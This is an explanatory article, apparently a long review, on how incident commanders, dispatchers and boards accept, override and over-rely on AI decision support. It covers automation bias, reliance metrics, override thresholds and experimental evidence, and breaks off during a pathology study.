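# AI decision support in critical incidents and business strategy: how people accept, override and over-rely on it

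## What AI contributes to an urgent or strategic decision

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally makes and answers for. Fire services, police forces, ambulance control rooms and company boards use such systems for jobs as different as forecasting how a fire will spread, ranking the emergency calls in a queue and drafting a briefing on a rival firm. Whether the advice helps depends on how accurate the software is and on how that person uses it. People follow wrong advice that they could have caught, and they reject correct advice that would have prevented a mistake. Psychologists studied both problems in aviation and medicine long before today's AI existed.

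### Critical incidents and strategic decisions

Researchers who study emergency command usually define a critical incident as a non-routine event that demands expertise and in which a wrong decision can cause deaths or property loss. For British police, the College of Policing's *Introduction and types of critical incidents* (2013) instead defines it as an incident where the police response will probably greatly raise or damage the trust that the victim, the victim's family or the wider community has in the police. The Metropolitan Police adopted this definition after a 1999 public inquiry into its investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, in London.

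Police treat an incident as critical when public confidence is at stake, whatever its scale. A string of harassment complaints can become a critical incident, while a terrorist bombing belongs to a separate category, the major incident, according to teaching material from the University of Law. The College gives the example of Fiona Pilkington, who killed herself and her disabled daughter in 2007 after years of abuse around their home. Officers had too often handled her reports in isolation. Software that ranked incidents by physical danger alone would probably have placed each report near the bottom.

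A strategic business decision commits a large share of a company's money, people or reputation to a course that is expensive to reverse. Examples include buying a competitor, entering a new country and closing a factory. Setting tomorrow's price for one product is not strategic, but choosing the policy that determines thousands of prices may be.

| | Emergency | Strategic business decision |
|---|---|---|
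| Time available | Seconds or minutes at the scene; hours or days in a strategic command centre | Usually weeks or months |
| Speed of feedback | Often minutes, but much longer in large disasters | Months or years, with market changes mixed in |
| Reversibility | A commander can change tactics quickly; nobody can reverse a death | A company can often withdraw, at high cost |
| Who answers for it | The commander and the service, to inquiries, courts and the public | Executives and directors, to shareholders, regulators and courts |

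Urgent decisions allow less time than strategic ones, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. One commander interviewed for *Prehospital major incident management* advised colleagues to take 20 to 30 seconds to form a picture before entering even a chaotic scene, which is enough time for a short warning but not for a report. People further up the hierarchy have more time. In *The Handbook of Decision Making in Incident and Emergency Management*, a 2026 guide for Australian fire and emergency services, Drummond, Bearman and colleagues describe how events overwhelm the first officer to arrive while the distant operations centre finds the pace agonisingly slow. A strategic commander in a week-long flood may have more in common with a chief executive than with a firefighter at the scene.

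People use feedback to learn when they should trust a tool. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the fire is spreading as forecast, but a board that buys a company based on a forecast waits years for the result and never sees what would have happened if it had declined.

The two settings are more alike in accountability than they look. Drummond and colleagues note that communities, media and politicians often judge a decision by its outcome, even when the decision was sound and an unforecast change of wind caused the bad result. Shareholders do much the same. The College of Policing warns that fear of blame may stop officers from deciding at all.

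### Who commands, and how commanders decide

The incident commander has authority over the response to an emergency. In the United States, according to *Modeling Wildfire Incident Complexity Dynamics*, officials of the responsible agency set the strategic objectives for a wildfire and delegate authority to an incident commander, who decides how to meet them. The commander's organisation grows with the complexity of the fire, from Type 5, the simplest, to Type 1, the most complex.

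British services divide command into strategic, tactical and operational levels, often known as gold, silver and bronze. The gold commander sets the aims and limits, silver turns them into a plan, and bronze commanders carry it out on the ground. The Australian handbook uses the labels differently, placing the tactical commander at the scene. *A retrospective observational study of medical incident command and decision-making* describes a Norwegian system in which a police officer has overall command while an ambulance commander and a physician jointly run the health response. Advice for "the commander" may therefore have to reach several people with authority over different decisions.

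Experienced commanders mostly act by recognising the kind of situation they face, rather than by following the sequence that command manuals have tended to describe: assess the situation, list the options, compare them, choose, act. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) drew on interviews in which 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, each went back over a difficult incident. It examined 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. In over 80% of these, the commander recognised the situation as typical of a familiar kind and took the action that usually goes with it. There was evidence that the commander had weighed two or more options against each other in fewer than 12%.

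Klein and colleagues named this process recognition-primed decision making. A commander reads the cues (the colour of the smoke, the type of building) and matches them to a remembered pattern, which suggests a goal and an obvious first action. If the commander doubts that action, he or she imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work, and changes or drops it if not. If no pattern matches, the commander has to build a story that would explain the cues. The commander considers options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough.

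Interviews depend on memory, and the firefighters rarely saw themselves as choosing between alternatives, so the researchers had to infer many of the decision points. But the interviewers probed for deliberate comparison before accepting any other account, which should have made comparison easier to find. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) gathered better evidence for *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* by fitting head-mounted cameras to 23 British commanders and recording 33 real incidents. Commanders most often went straight from assessing the situation to carrying out a plan, without a visible planning phase, and showed little sign of thinking ahead to the consequences. The pattern held across incidents with different levels of risk and time pressure, so haste alone does not explain it.

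Recognition fails when an unfamiliar danger looks like a familiar one. In 2013 firefighters in West, Texas, fought a fire at a fertiliser depot much as they would have fought any building fire, and several of them died when the ammonium nitrate inside exploded. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) points out that the visible cues favoured that routine and that the crews did not know how quickly the ammonium nitrate could explode.

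Software could help here, but designers have often misjudged what commanders need. A screen of scored alternatives helps commanders compare options, which most never do. Kern and colleagues see this mismatch as a key reason why front-line officers have adopted so little decision support. A warning that the stored chemical could detonate would have helped the Texas crews more, because it would have corrected the understanding of the situation that guided their actions. Commanders may also have time for a little deliberation. Drummond and colleagues report research in which British commanders learned to ask themselves why they were acting, what they expected to happen and whether the benefit was worth the risk. They deliberated more without taking longer to decide.

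### The four stages a system can automate

"Using AI for a decision" can mean anything from transcribing a phone call to closing a valve. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way to separate these uses. It divides a task into four stages and treats the degree of automation at each as a separate design choice.

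| Stage | Emergency example | Business example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Transcribing an emergency call and picking out the address | Collecting rivals' prices and company filings |
| Analysing it | Forecasting where a wildfire will be in two hours | Forecasting demand for a new product |
| Recommending a decision | Proposing which ambulance to send | Proposing which company to buy |
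| Acting | Dispatching the ambulance automatically | Changing online prices automatically |

How much a system automates matters as much as which stage it automates. The ten-step scale that Parasuraman and colleagues use for decisions runs from the person doing everything to the computer acting without the person. At one of two similar steps in the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At the next, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. The difference is large for a dispatcher with three phones ringing, because doing nothing blocks the action under the first design and permits it under the second.

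AI can influence a decision before it recommends anything, even when a human makes the final choice, because people choose from the options they are shown. Suppose that forty emergency calls are waiting and the screen shows only the eight that the software ranks highest. If the software wrongly ranks a stroke thirtieth, the dispatcher never sees that call. Similarly, a board that reads summaries of five takeover targets out of two hundred does not see the other 195. A summary can also omit the one caveat that would have changed the reader's mind, and the reader cannot tell from the summary that anything is missing.

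The order of a list affects decisions even when every item is visible. Drummond and colleagues list anchoring, the pull of an initial judgement on later ones, among the common biases in emergency management. A commander who takes the first workable option is likely to choose whatever is at the top of the list. Wording can also influence judgement. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their texts and the opinions they held moved towards the chatbot's suggestions. The participants were not commanding an incident, but the finding may also apply to briefing notes written with a chatbot's help.

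### Predictive models, optimisers and generative AI

The mistakes that a person has to catch depend on the kind of software.

A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to estimate something unknown, such as next quarter's sales or the chance that a caller's relative is in cardiac arrest. Its ordinary errors are false alarms, misses and estimates that are too high or too low, and an organisation with enough records can count them. Cases unlike anything in the training data are the dangerous ones. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a normally reliable medical model can respond to such a case with a confident but wrong estimate of low cancer risk instead of failing safely. A commander's own pattern recognition is also weakest in novel situations, so the human and the model may fail at the same time.

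An optimiser searches for the plan that scores best on a stated goal within stated limits. It can be used to plan where to station ambulances or how to divide a budget among projects. Its advice can be bad even when its calculations are correct, because the goal left something out. If the goal is the lowest average response time, for example, the best plan may leave a thinly populated valley without ambulance cover. Checking the calculations will not reveal this, so somebody has to check what the optimiser was minimising and whether its data on roads and staff are up to date.

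Generative AI produces new text, images or code, and its characteristic error is the hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of court filings that cited nonexistent precedents and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that the company did not offer. In early 2026 they found that hallucinations had generally become rarer, but that mistakes remained common on more complex tasks. But an anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, remarked that because these tools are "nearly accurate", users lose their suspicion over time and miss the really big errors.

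One product may combine a language model that summarises incoming reports, a predictive model that turns the summary into a risk score, and an optimiser that assigns crews by that score. If the summary contains an invented detail, it can distort the deployment plan, and nothing in the plan shows the commander where the error came from. AI agents, which carry out actions themselves, give people fewer chances to step in before an error does harm.

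### Terms for how people use advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant. For example, a controller might believe the map on the screen over two callers who both describe a different street. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the classic definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which automated cues replace vigilant information seeking. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as when a dispatcher sends the crew to the address the software extracted although the caller gave another. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a finance director overlooks a failing supplier because the risk dashboard showed no warning.

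A decision aid that is useful overall can still cause errors, both when it gives a wrong alert and when it fails to give one. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software. Prescribing differs from emergency command, but the result shows why average accuracy is not enough to judge whether a system is safe to rely on.

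*Over-reliance* is following wrong advice when the person could have judged correctly without it. Companies often use the word more loosely. One corporate guideline in *Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, applies it whenever users accept incorrect or incomplete output. That would include a doctor who accepts a wrong answer when no doctor could have given a better one, a case the narrower definition excludes. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice and making a worse decision as a result, as when a call-taker dismisses a correct cardiac arrest alert and sends the ambulance at low priority. One possible reason is *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human judgment even when the algorithm is known to be more accurate.

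An *override* is a recorded decision to depart from what the system recommended. Overrides can be wise or foolish, so a high override rate does not by itself show that people distrust the system too much. The aim is *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in each case. For example, a commander might accept the system's forecast of how a fire will spread over grassland but doubt its forecast for a chemical plant. Some designers try to build calibrated trust through *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them record their own answer first.

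A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which a system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, a price change might wait for a manager's click. The phrase is often used for weaker arrangements too. In a passage that *Unmitigated* quotes, the software company Palantir applies it to people who sit in self-driving vehicles, and warns that they can make an emergency worse because they aren't ready to take over after a long period of inactivity. These people are on standby and approve nothing in advance. A manager who clicks "accept" four hundred times a day does approve every output, but the clicks alone don't show that the manager examined any of them.

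## How to tell over-reliance from justified trust

To judge whether staff rely too much on a system, a manager needs to know which of its recommendations were right, as well as how often staff accept them. Suppose staff accept 95% of recommendations. If the system is right 99% of the time, they are rejecting some correct recommendations, but if it is right 70% of the time, they are accepting many wrong ones.

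Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a caller needs an ambulance immediately, and gets 50 wrong. Staff override it 50 times, correcting 10 of its errors and replacing 40 right answers with wrong ones.

| | Staff followed the advice | Staff rejected the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Advice wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

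Staff overturn 40 of the system's right answers and catch 10 of its errors, so the final answer is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, while the system alone would have been right in 950. On a dashboard, this would still look like perfect calibration, because the system is right 95% of the time and staff accept its advice 95% of the time.

The staff's 50 overrides caught 10 errors, whereas 50 chosen at random would have caught two or three on average, so the staff weren't just guessing. But they still didn't improve on the system, because its right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by 19 to 1 and most of their overrides were wrong. On yes-or-no questions, people improve on a system only if more than half of their overrides are correct.

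The table gives two conditional probabilities, each calculated only over the cases in which that kind of mistake was possible:

- P(followed | advice wrong) = 40/50 = 80%
- P(rejected | advice right) = 40/950 = 4.2%

Many studies use measures that can't distinguish over-reliance from justified trust, because they don't account for whether the AI's advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often people switched to a different answer after seeing its advice. Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness, since people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

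### Adding the person's first judgement

The 80% figure overstates over-reliance, because some of those 40 callers would have received the wrong answer even without the software. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a real example of the same problem, from 122 questions on which confidence was low. Seeing the model's answers greatly improved people's accuracy on the 46 questions the model got right and made no meaningful difference on the 76 it got wrong. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of over-reliance, and participants did adopt the model's wrong answers more often than not. But because accuracy on those questions barely changed, many participants would probably have got them wrong without help.

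The way to find out is to record each person's answer before the advice appears. Suppose the staff in the example had done so, with these results:

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 790 | Agreement |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 120 | The advice corrected the person |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 40 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 | The person caught an error |
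| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Shared error |

(Two other combinations are possible, in which someone abandons an answer that the advice has just confirmed. They are left at zero here.)

The rates now become:

- Over-reliance rate = P(final wrong | first right, advice wrong) = 10/20 = 50%
- Under-reliance rate = P(final wrong | first wrong, advice right) = 40/160 = 25%

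Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use the complements of these rates. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of cases in which people keep a right answer despite wrong advice, and "relative AI reliance" is the share in which they give up a wrong answer for right advice. In the example, these are 50% and 75%.

Of the 40 errors that staff let through, 30 were ones they had already made in their own first judgements. Telling staff to be more sceptical of the software would do little about those 30, because they already agreed with it. To catch them, staff would need better training or another source of information. Going by their first judgements, staff alone would have been right in 810 cases. The same results therefore support both the claim that the system raised accuracy from 81% to 92% and the claim that staff lowered it from 95% to 92%.

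First judgements are an imperfect measure of what people could have done alone. Someone whose first answer was wrong might have looked further if the software had not confirmed it, so the system may have partly caused what looks like a shared error. A dispatcher who sees advice while the caller is still speaking never forms a separate first answer, so an organisation would need a comparison group working without the system.

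### When to override

Counting cases treats every mistake as equally bad. To allow for unequal costs, let $q$ be the probability that the advice is right in the case at hand, given everything the person knows. Let $C_F$ be the cost of following wrong advice and $C_O$ the cost of rejecting right advice. Following the advice has an expected cost of $(1-q)C_F$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $qC_O$. It is better to override when

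$$qC_O < (1-q)C_F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_O}.$$

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, a person should override advice only when it is more likely wrong than right. In the 1,000 cases, the advice that staff overrode was right 40 times out of 50, so under that assumption the overrides did more harm than good. Taken together, they do more good than harm once following wrong advice is more than four times as harmful as rejecting right advice. If each error staff caught was a missed cardiac arrest and each mistaken override sent out one unnecessary ambulance, they were right to override, even though doing so reduced the number of right answers from 950 to 920.

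Suppose an incident commander's software forecasts that a wildfire will not reach a village overnight and advises against evacuation. The commander judges that leaving people in the path of the fire would be 19 times as bad as a needless evacuation, and so should follow the advice only if at least 19/(19 + 1), or 95%, sure of the forecast. If smoke reports from the ridge leave the commander only 90% sure, the village should be evacuated, even though the software is probably right. Nine out of ten such evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary, and an auditor who looks only at outcomes will record those as under-reliance.

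If the software had advised evacuating, the harms would be reversed. Following wrong advice would do 1 unit of harm and rejecting right advice 19, so the commander should override only if the chance that the software is right falls below 5%. The commander should therefore overrule advice against evacuating far more readily than advice to evacuate.

The rule compares only two options, but a commander may have time for a third, such as sending someone to look. At 90% confidence, following the advice against evacuation has an expected loss of 1.9 needless evacuations, and overriding it has an expected loss of 0.9. Even a perfectly reliable check is therefore worth making only if its own expected loss, including any from the delay, is no more than 0.9 of a needless evacuation.

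Suppose a system recommends buying a company. The buyer loses £80 million if the recommendation is wrong and gains £40 million if it is right. Rejecting good advice therefore costs £40 million in lost profit, and the threshold is 80/120, or about 67%. A board that gives the recommendation a 60% chance of being right should decline, because the purchase would lose £8 million on average. The threshold also depends on whether the board can wait. If it could buy in six months for £5 million more, rejecting good advice now would cost only £5 million, and the board should be at least 94% sure before buying immediately.

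Estimating $q$ is hard because it is the chance that the system is right this time, and the system's overall accuracy is only a starting point. In the 1,000 cases, staff at first disagreed with the system 180 times, and the system was right in 160 of those. Someone who knows only that their answer differs from the system's should therefore lower $q$ from 95% to 89%. If wrongly accepting the advice and wrongly overriding it would do equal harm, that person should still accept it. Overriding it would require a more specific reason for doubt, such as a detail from the caller that never reached the software.

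A system can help if its stated confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this by giving people advice from several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more likely a person was to end up more accurate than both the AI and their own first answers. Equally accurate systems can therefore differ a good deal in how useful they are.

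Agreeing on how much harm each choice could do is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because it means weighing lives against disruption, and because the person deciding may not weigh them as the public would. A commander who expects more blame for overruling the software than for following it will count that blame against overriding, and will override too rarely.

### The West Point experiment

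Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an initial answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle as automation bias among people who know just enough to be overconfident. But they counted switches to right and wrong answers alike, so the curve shows how readily people changed their answers, whether or not they should have.

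In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had at most ten seconds to compare the wings and tail in a picture with a guide. To separate over-reliance from justified trust, the researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

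| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| "Automation bias": switched to wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same error, in a model restricted to rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion": did not switch to right advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets made automation bias errors less than half as often as the public on either measure, but the rates roughly double from the first row to the second, mostly because the denominator changes. The 516 cadet rounds in the first row are about as many as the design would produce if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could follow wrong advice in them, and counting them lowers the rate. The model in the second row leaves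 them out and also adjusts for age, sex, trust in AI, background in AI and practice scores.

The rate at which AI advice leads people to abandon a right answer should be calculated only from rounds in which the advice was wrong and the first answer was right. Kahn and colleagues do not report that rate. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If those scores carried over to the easier rounds, the rates would be very roughly 11% for cadets and 35% for the public.

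The aversion figures are much less informative. The researchers counted every failure to switch to correct advice as aversion. The number of rounds implies that this included participants whose first answer already matched the advice. That would explain why about 45% of all rounds, or about 90% of those with correct advice, were counted as aversion. It also undermines the study's conclusion that participants were more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

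The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots spread widely in between. The researchers reasonably argue that identifying an aircraft from its shape does not depend on knowing about new technology, but attitudes to AI advice may have changed. The experiment also could not test omission errors, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer. Finally, the AI was right only about half the time. Someone who can identify three aircraft in four is right to ignore such an adviser, but the cadets' resistance may not be desirable when the system is right 95% of the time.

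One result suggests that cadets adjusted their trust to what they knew about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The comparison group switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Military training might explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI, and the study cannot separate these causes.

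### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, can show whether the 1,000-case example is typical. Researchers usually compare the team's score with that of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) express this comparison as an index, which is the team's score minus the better solo score, divided by the better solo score. The example gives (920 − 950)/950, or about −3%. They also propose regularly testing people with the AI switched off, since people's unaided performance may decline as they come to depend on it. They have tried their measures only in a simulation.

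*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' g, which measures differences between groups in standard deviations, so that studies with different scoring systems could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The example has the same pattern, with 92% for the team, 81% for staff alone and 95% for the system alone.

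When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of the two tasks below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
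| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI has got it wrong. Participants working alone did little better than chance on the hotel reviews, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but it fits the override rule, because someone who cannot judge the case cannot estimate $q$.

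These experiments mostly used AI from before today's language models, but newer work on generative AI also found losses. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of studies, 420 papers in all. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Earlier results had left open the possibility that the losses might be disappearing, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

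The comparison with the better of the two uses only 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI alone. Dropping the eight most unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. The results varied greatly between experiments. Teams did better when people and the AI divided the task between them than when they didn't, although other differences between the studies could explain this.

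The averages are evidence against assuming that a human check makes a good system better. As AI overtakes people on more tasks, more reviewers will be in the same position as the participants who judged the hotel reviews. But the averages don't show that organisations should remove the person wherever the AI scores higher. Accuracy scores usually count every error equally, and a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the few errors that would kill someone.

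Medicine is the well-studied field closest to emergency response, and its results are similar. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI improved clinicians' performance, especially that of junior clinicians, but that clinician and AI together rarely outperformed whichever of them was better alone. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output. Asking people to record a first judgement may therefore change the performance it is meant to measure.

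Evidence on language models specifically is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies for *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy. They estimated that clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with anything from serious harm to a huge benefit.

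## Why people accept wrong advice

People who follow wrong advice could often have seen that it was wrong, but they either did not look at the evidence or looked and believed the system anyway. An organisation needs to know which happened, because showing more evidence helps only people who look at it, and teaching staff to distrust the system helps only those who trusted it too much.

### The flight-simulator experiment

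Much of the research goes back to a simple flight simulation with 80 students. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had a computer monitoring the instruments with students who had only the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

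Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 3%. The gap can't be due to inattentive students, since both groups faced the same task. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aid still raised the overall score from about 84 to about 89 correct responses out of 100, because it helped students catch routine events they would otherwise have missed. Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999 that the group without the aid did better, but on these figures it did so only on the events where the aid failed.

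Professionals made the same kind of mistake as the psychology students, who had little at stake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so even though cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that error.

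### Failing to look, or trusting too much

Jovchevski and colleagues sort the explanations into two groups. On the *heuristic account*, which Mosier and Skitka developed, people save effort by relying on the system's answer, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence. On the *overtrust account*, people believe the system is better than it is, so they may follow its advice even after seeing evidence against it.

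In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey linked automation bias to complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. People detect fewer faults when a system does a job than when they do it by hand. They traced both problems to overtrust and to the way people divide their attention. A controller who trusts the software turns to the other screens, and so isn't watching when it goes wrong.

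The two accounts lead to different predictions:

| | If people fail to look | If people trust too much |
|---|---|---|
| Putting contrary evidence in plain view | Prevents many errors | Prevents fewer, because people discount what they see |
| Telling people how often the system is wrong | Changes little unless they also check more | Prevents many errors |
| Who is most at risk | People with little attention or motivation to spare | People with the highest opinion of the system |

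The simulator results fit the heuristic account better. On average, students thought the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and all of them remembered that the other instruments were always accurate. They gave these estimates after the session, when they may have noticed some of the errors. Even so, an inflated opinion of the aid doesn't readily explain why students who underrated it followed its wrong advice.

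In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants studied another player's past choices and judged whether that player would cooperate with them. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, only 6% chose to cooperate themselves, but 44% did so when they were advised to by what was labelled as an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Overtrust explains this result better than a failure to look at the evidence, because these participants had already looked at it and reached a view.

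People can also keep high expectations of an automated aid after learning that it performs poorly. In work by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even though the researchers had told them that it had made twice as many errors as the participants had.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they consult it and defer to the system anyway. They consider the objection that, in the strong case, someone unsure of their own judgement may be right to defer to a system with a good record. They reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the user feels.

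That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the override rule implies that an unsure person should usually defer to a more accurate system. Jovchevski and colleagues' example of a loan officer is more convincing, because the officer ignores a specific reason to doubt the advice. The officer is reviewing a gig worker's application and knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but defers to it because it is generally accurate.

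### Reliability and the effort of checking

People have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. In another flight simulation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people missed more of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

Suppose a control-room operator needs 15 seconds to check an address that software has extracted from a call. If one address in 20 is wrong, the operator finds an error for every five minutes spent checking. If one in 1,000 is wrong, each error takes more than four hours to find. In general, a check is worth making when

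$$c < (1-r)\,d\,L,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the check, $r$ is the system's reliability, $d$ is the chance that the check exposes an error if there is one, and $L$ is the harm avoided. Raising $r$ from 95% to 99.9% makes each check worth a fiftieth as much. Checking less may then be reasonable, unless $L$ is a life. But an operator who has checked for weeks and found nothing will find it hard to keep going for the sake of $L$.

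People may catch a smaller share of a better system's errors and still be safer with it. For example, staff who catch 60% of 50 errors miss 20, while staff who catch 10% of 10 errors miss nine.

The effort of checking may also explain why there is evidence for both the heuristic and overtrust accounts. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in early work by Skitka's group, where all the relevant information was easy to see, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed advice that the information contradicted. In a study from 2000, that belief was only weakly related to commission errors. Skitka's group concluded that vigilance and effort matter much more than beliefs about computers when information is harder to obtain.

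The 120 final-year medical students in the electronic prescribing experiment followed wrong advice partly because they looked at less of the information that could have shown it was wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. People can act on a recommendation without working out for themselves what to do, which an analysis still requires.

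### Workload and expertise

Workload makes checking harder, and researchers long treated automation bias as a problem of people doing several things at once. In Skitka's simulator, for instance, students had a joystick tracking task that needed constant attention. But the aid did not significantly improve their tracking or make the session feel easier, so there is little sign that they used the attention they saved for that task.

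Lighter workloads would not eliminate automation bias. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found it in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias when an unreasonable workload leaves the operator no chance to check. If a dispatcher with five seconds per call passes on a wrong address, the staffing or the design caused the error.

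Expertise helps in some studies and not in others. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI advice made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, but the less experienced were more likely to follow it. The West Point cadets were better at the task than the public and switched to wrong advice less often. But in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

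One possible explanation is that experience protects against commission errors but encourages omission errors. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans is better at spotting a wrong recommendation. But a pilot who has flown thousands of hours with reliable instruments has also learned that no alert usually means no problem. None of the studies described here tested this explanation directly, and they differ in too many other ways to settle it.

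### Automation bias and anchoring among pathologists

When the answer is a number, advice can shift a person's estimate without replacing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. This percentage matters because one kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The participants made their estimates alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

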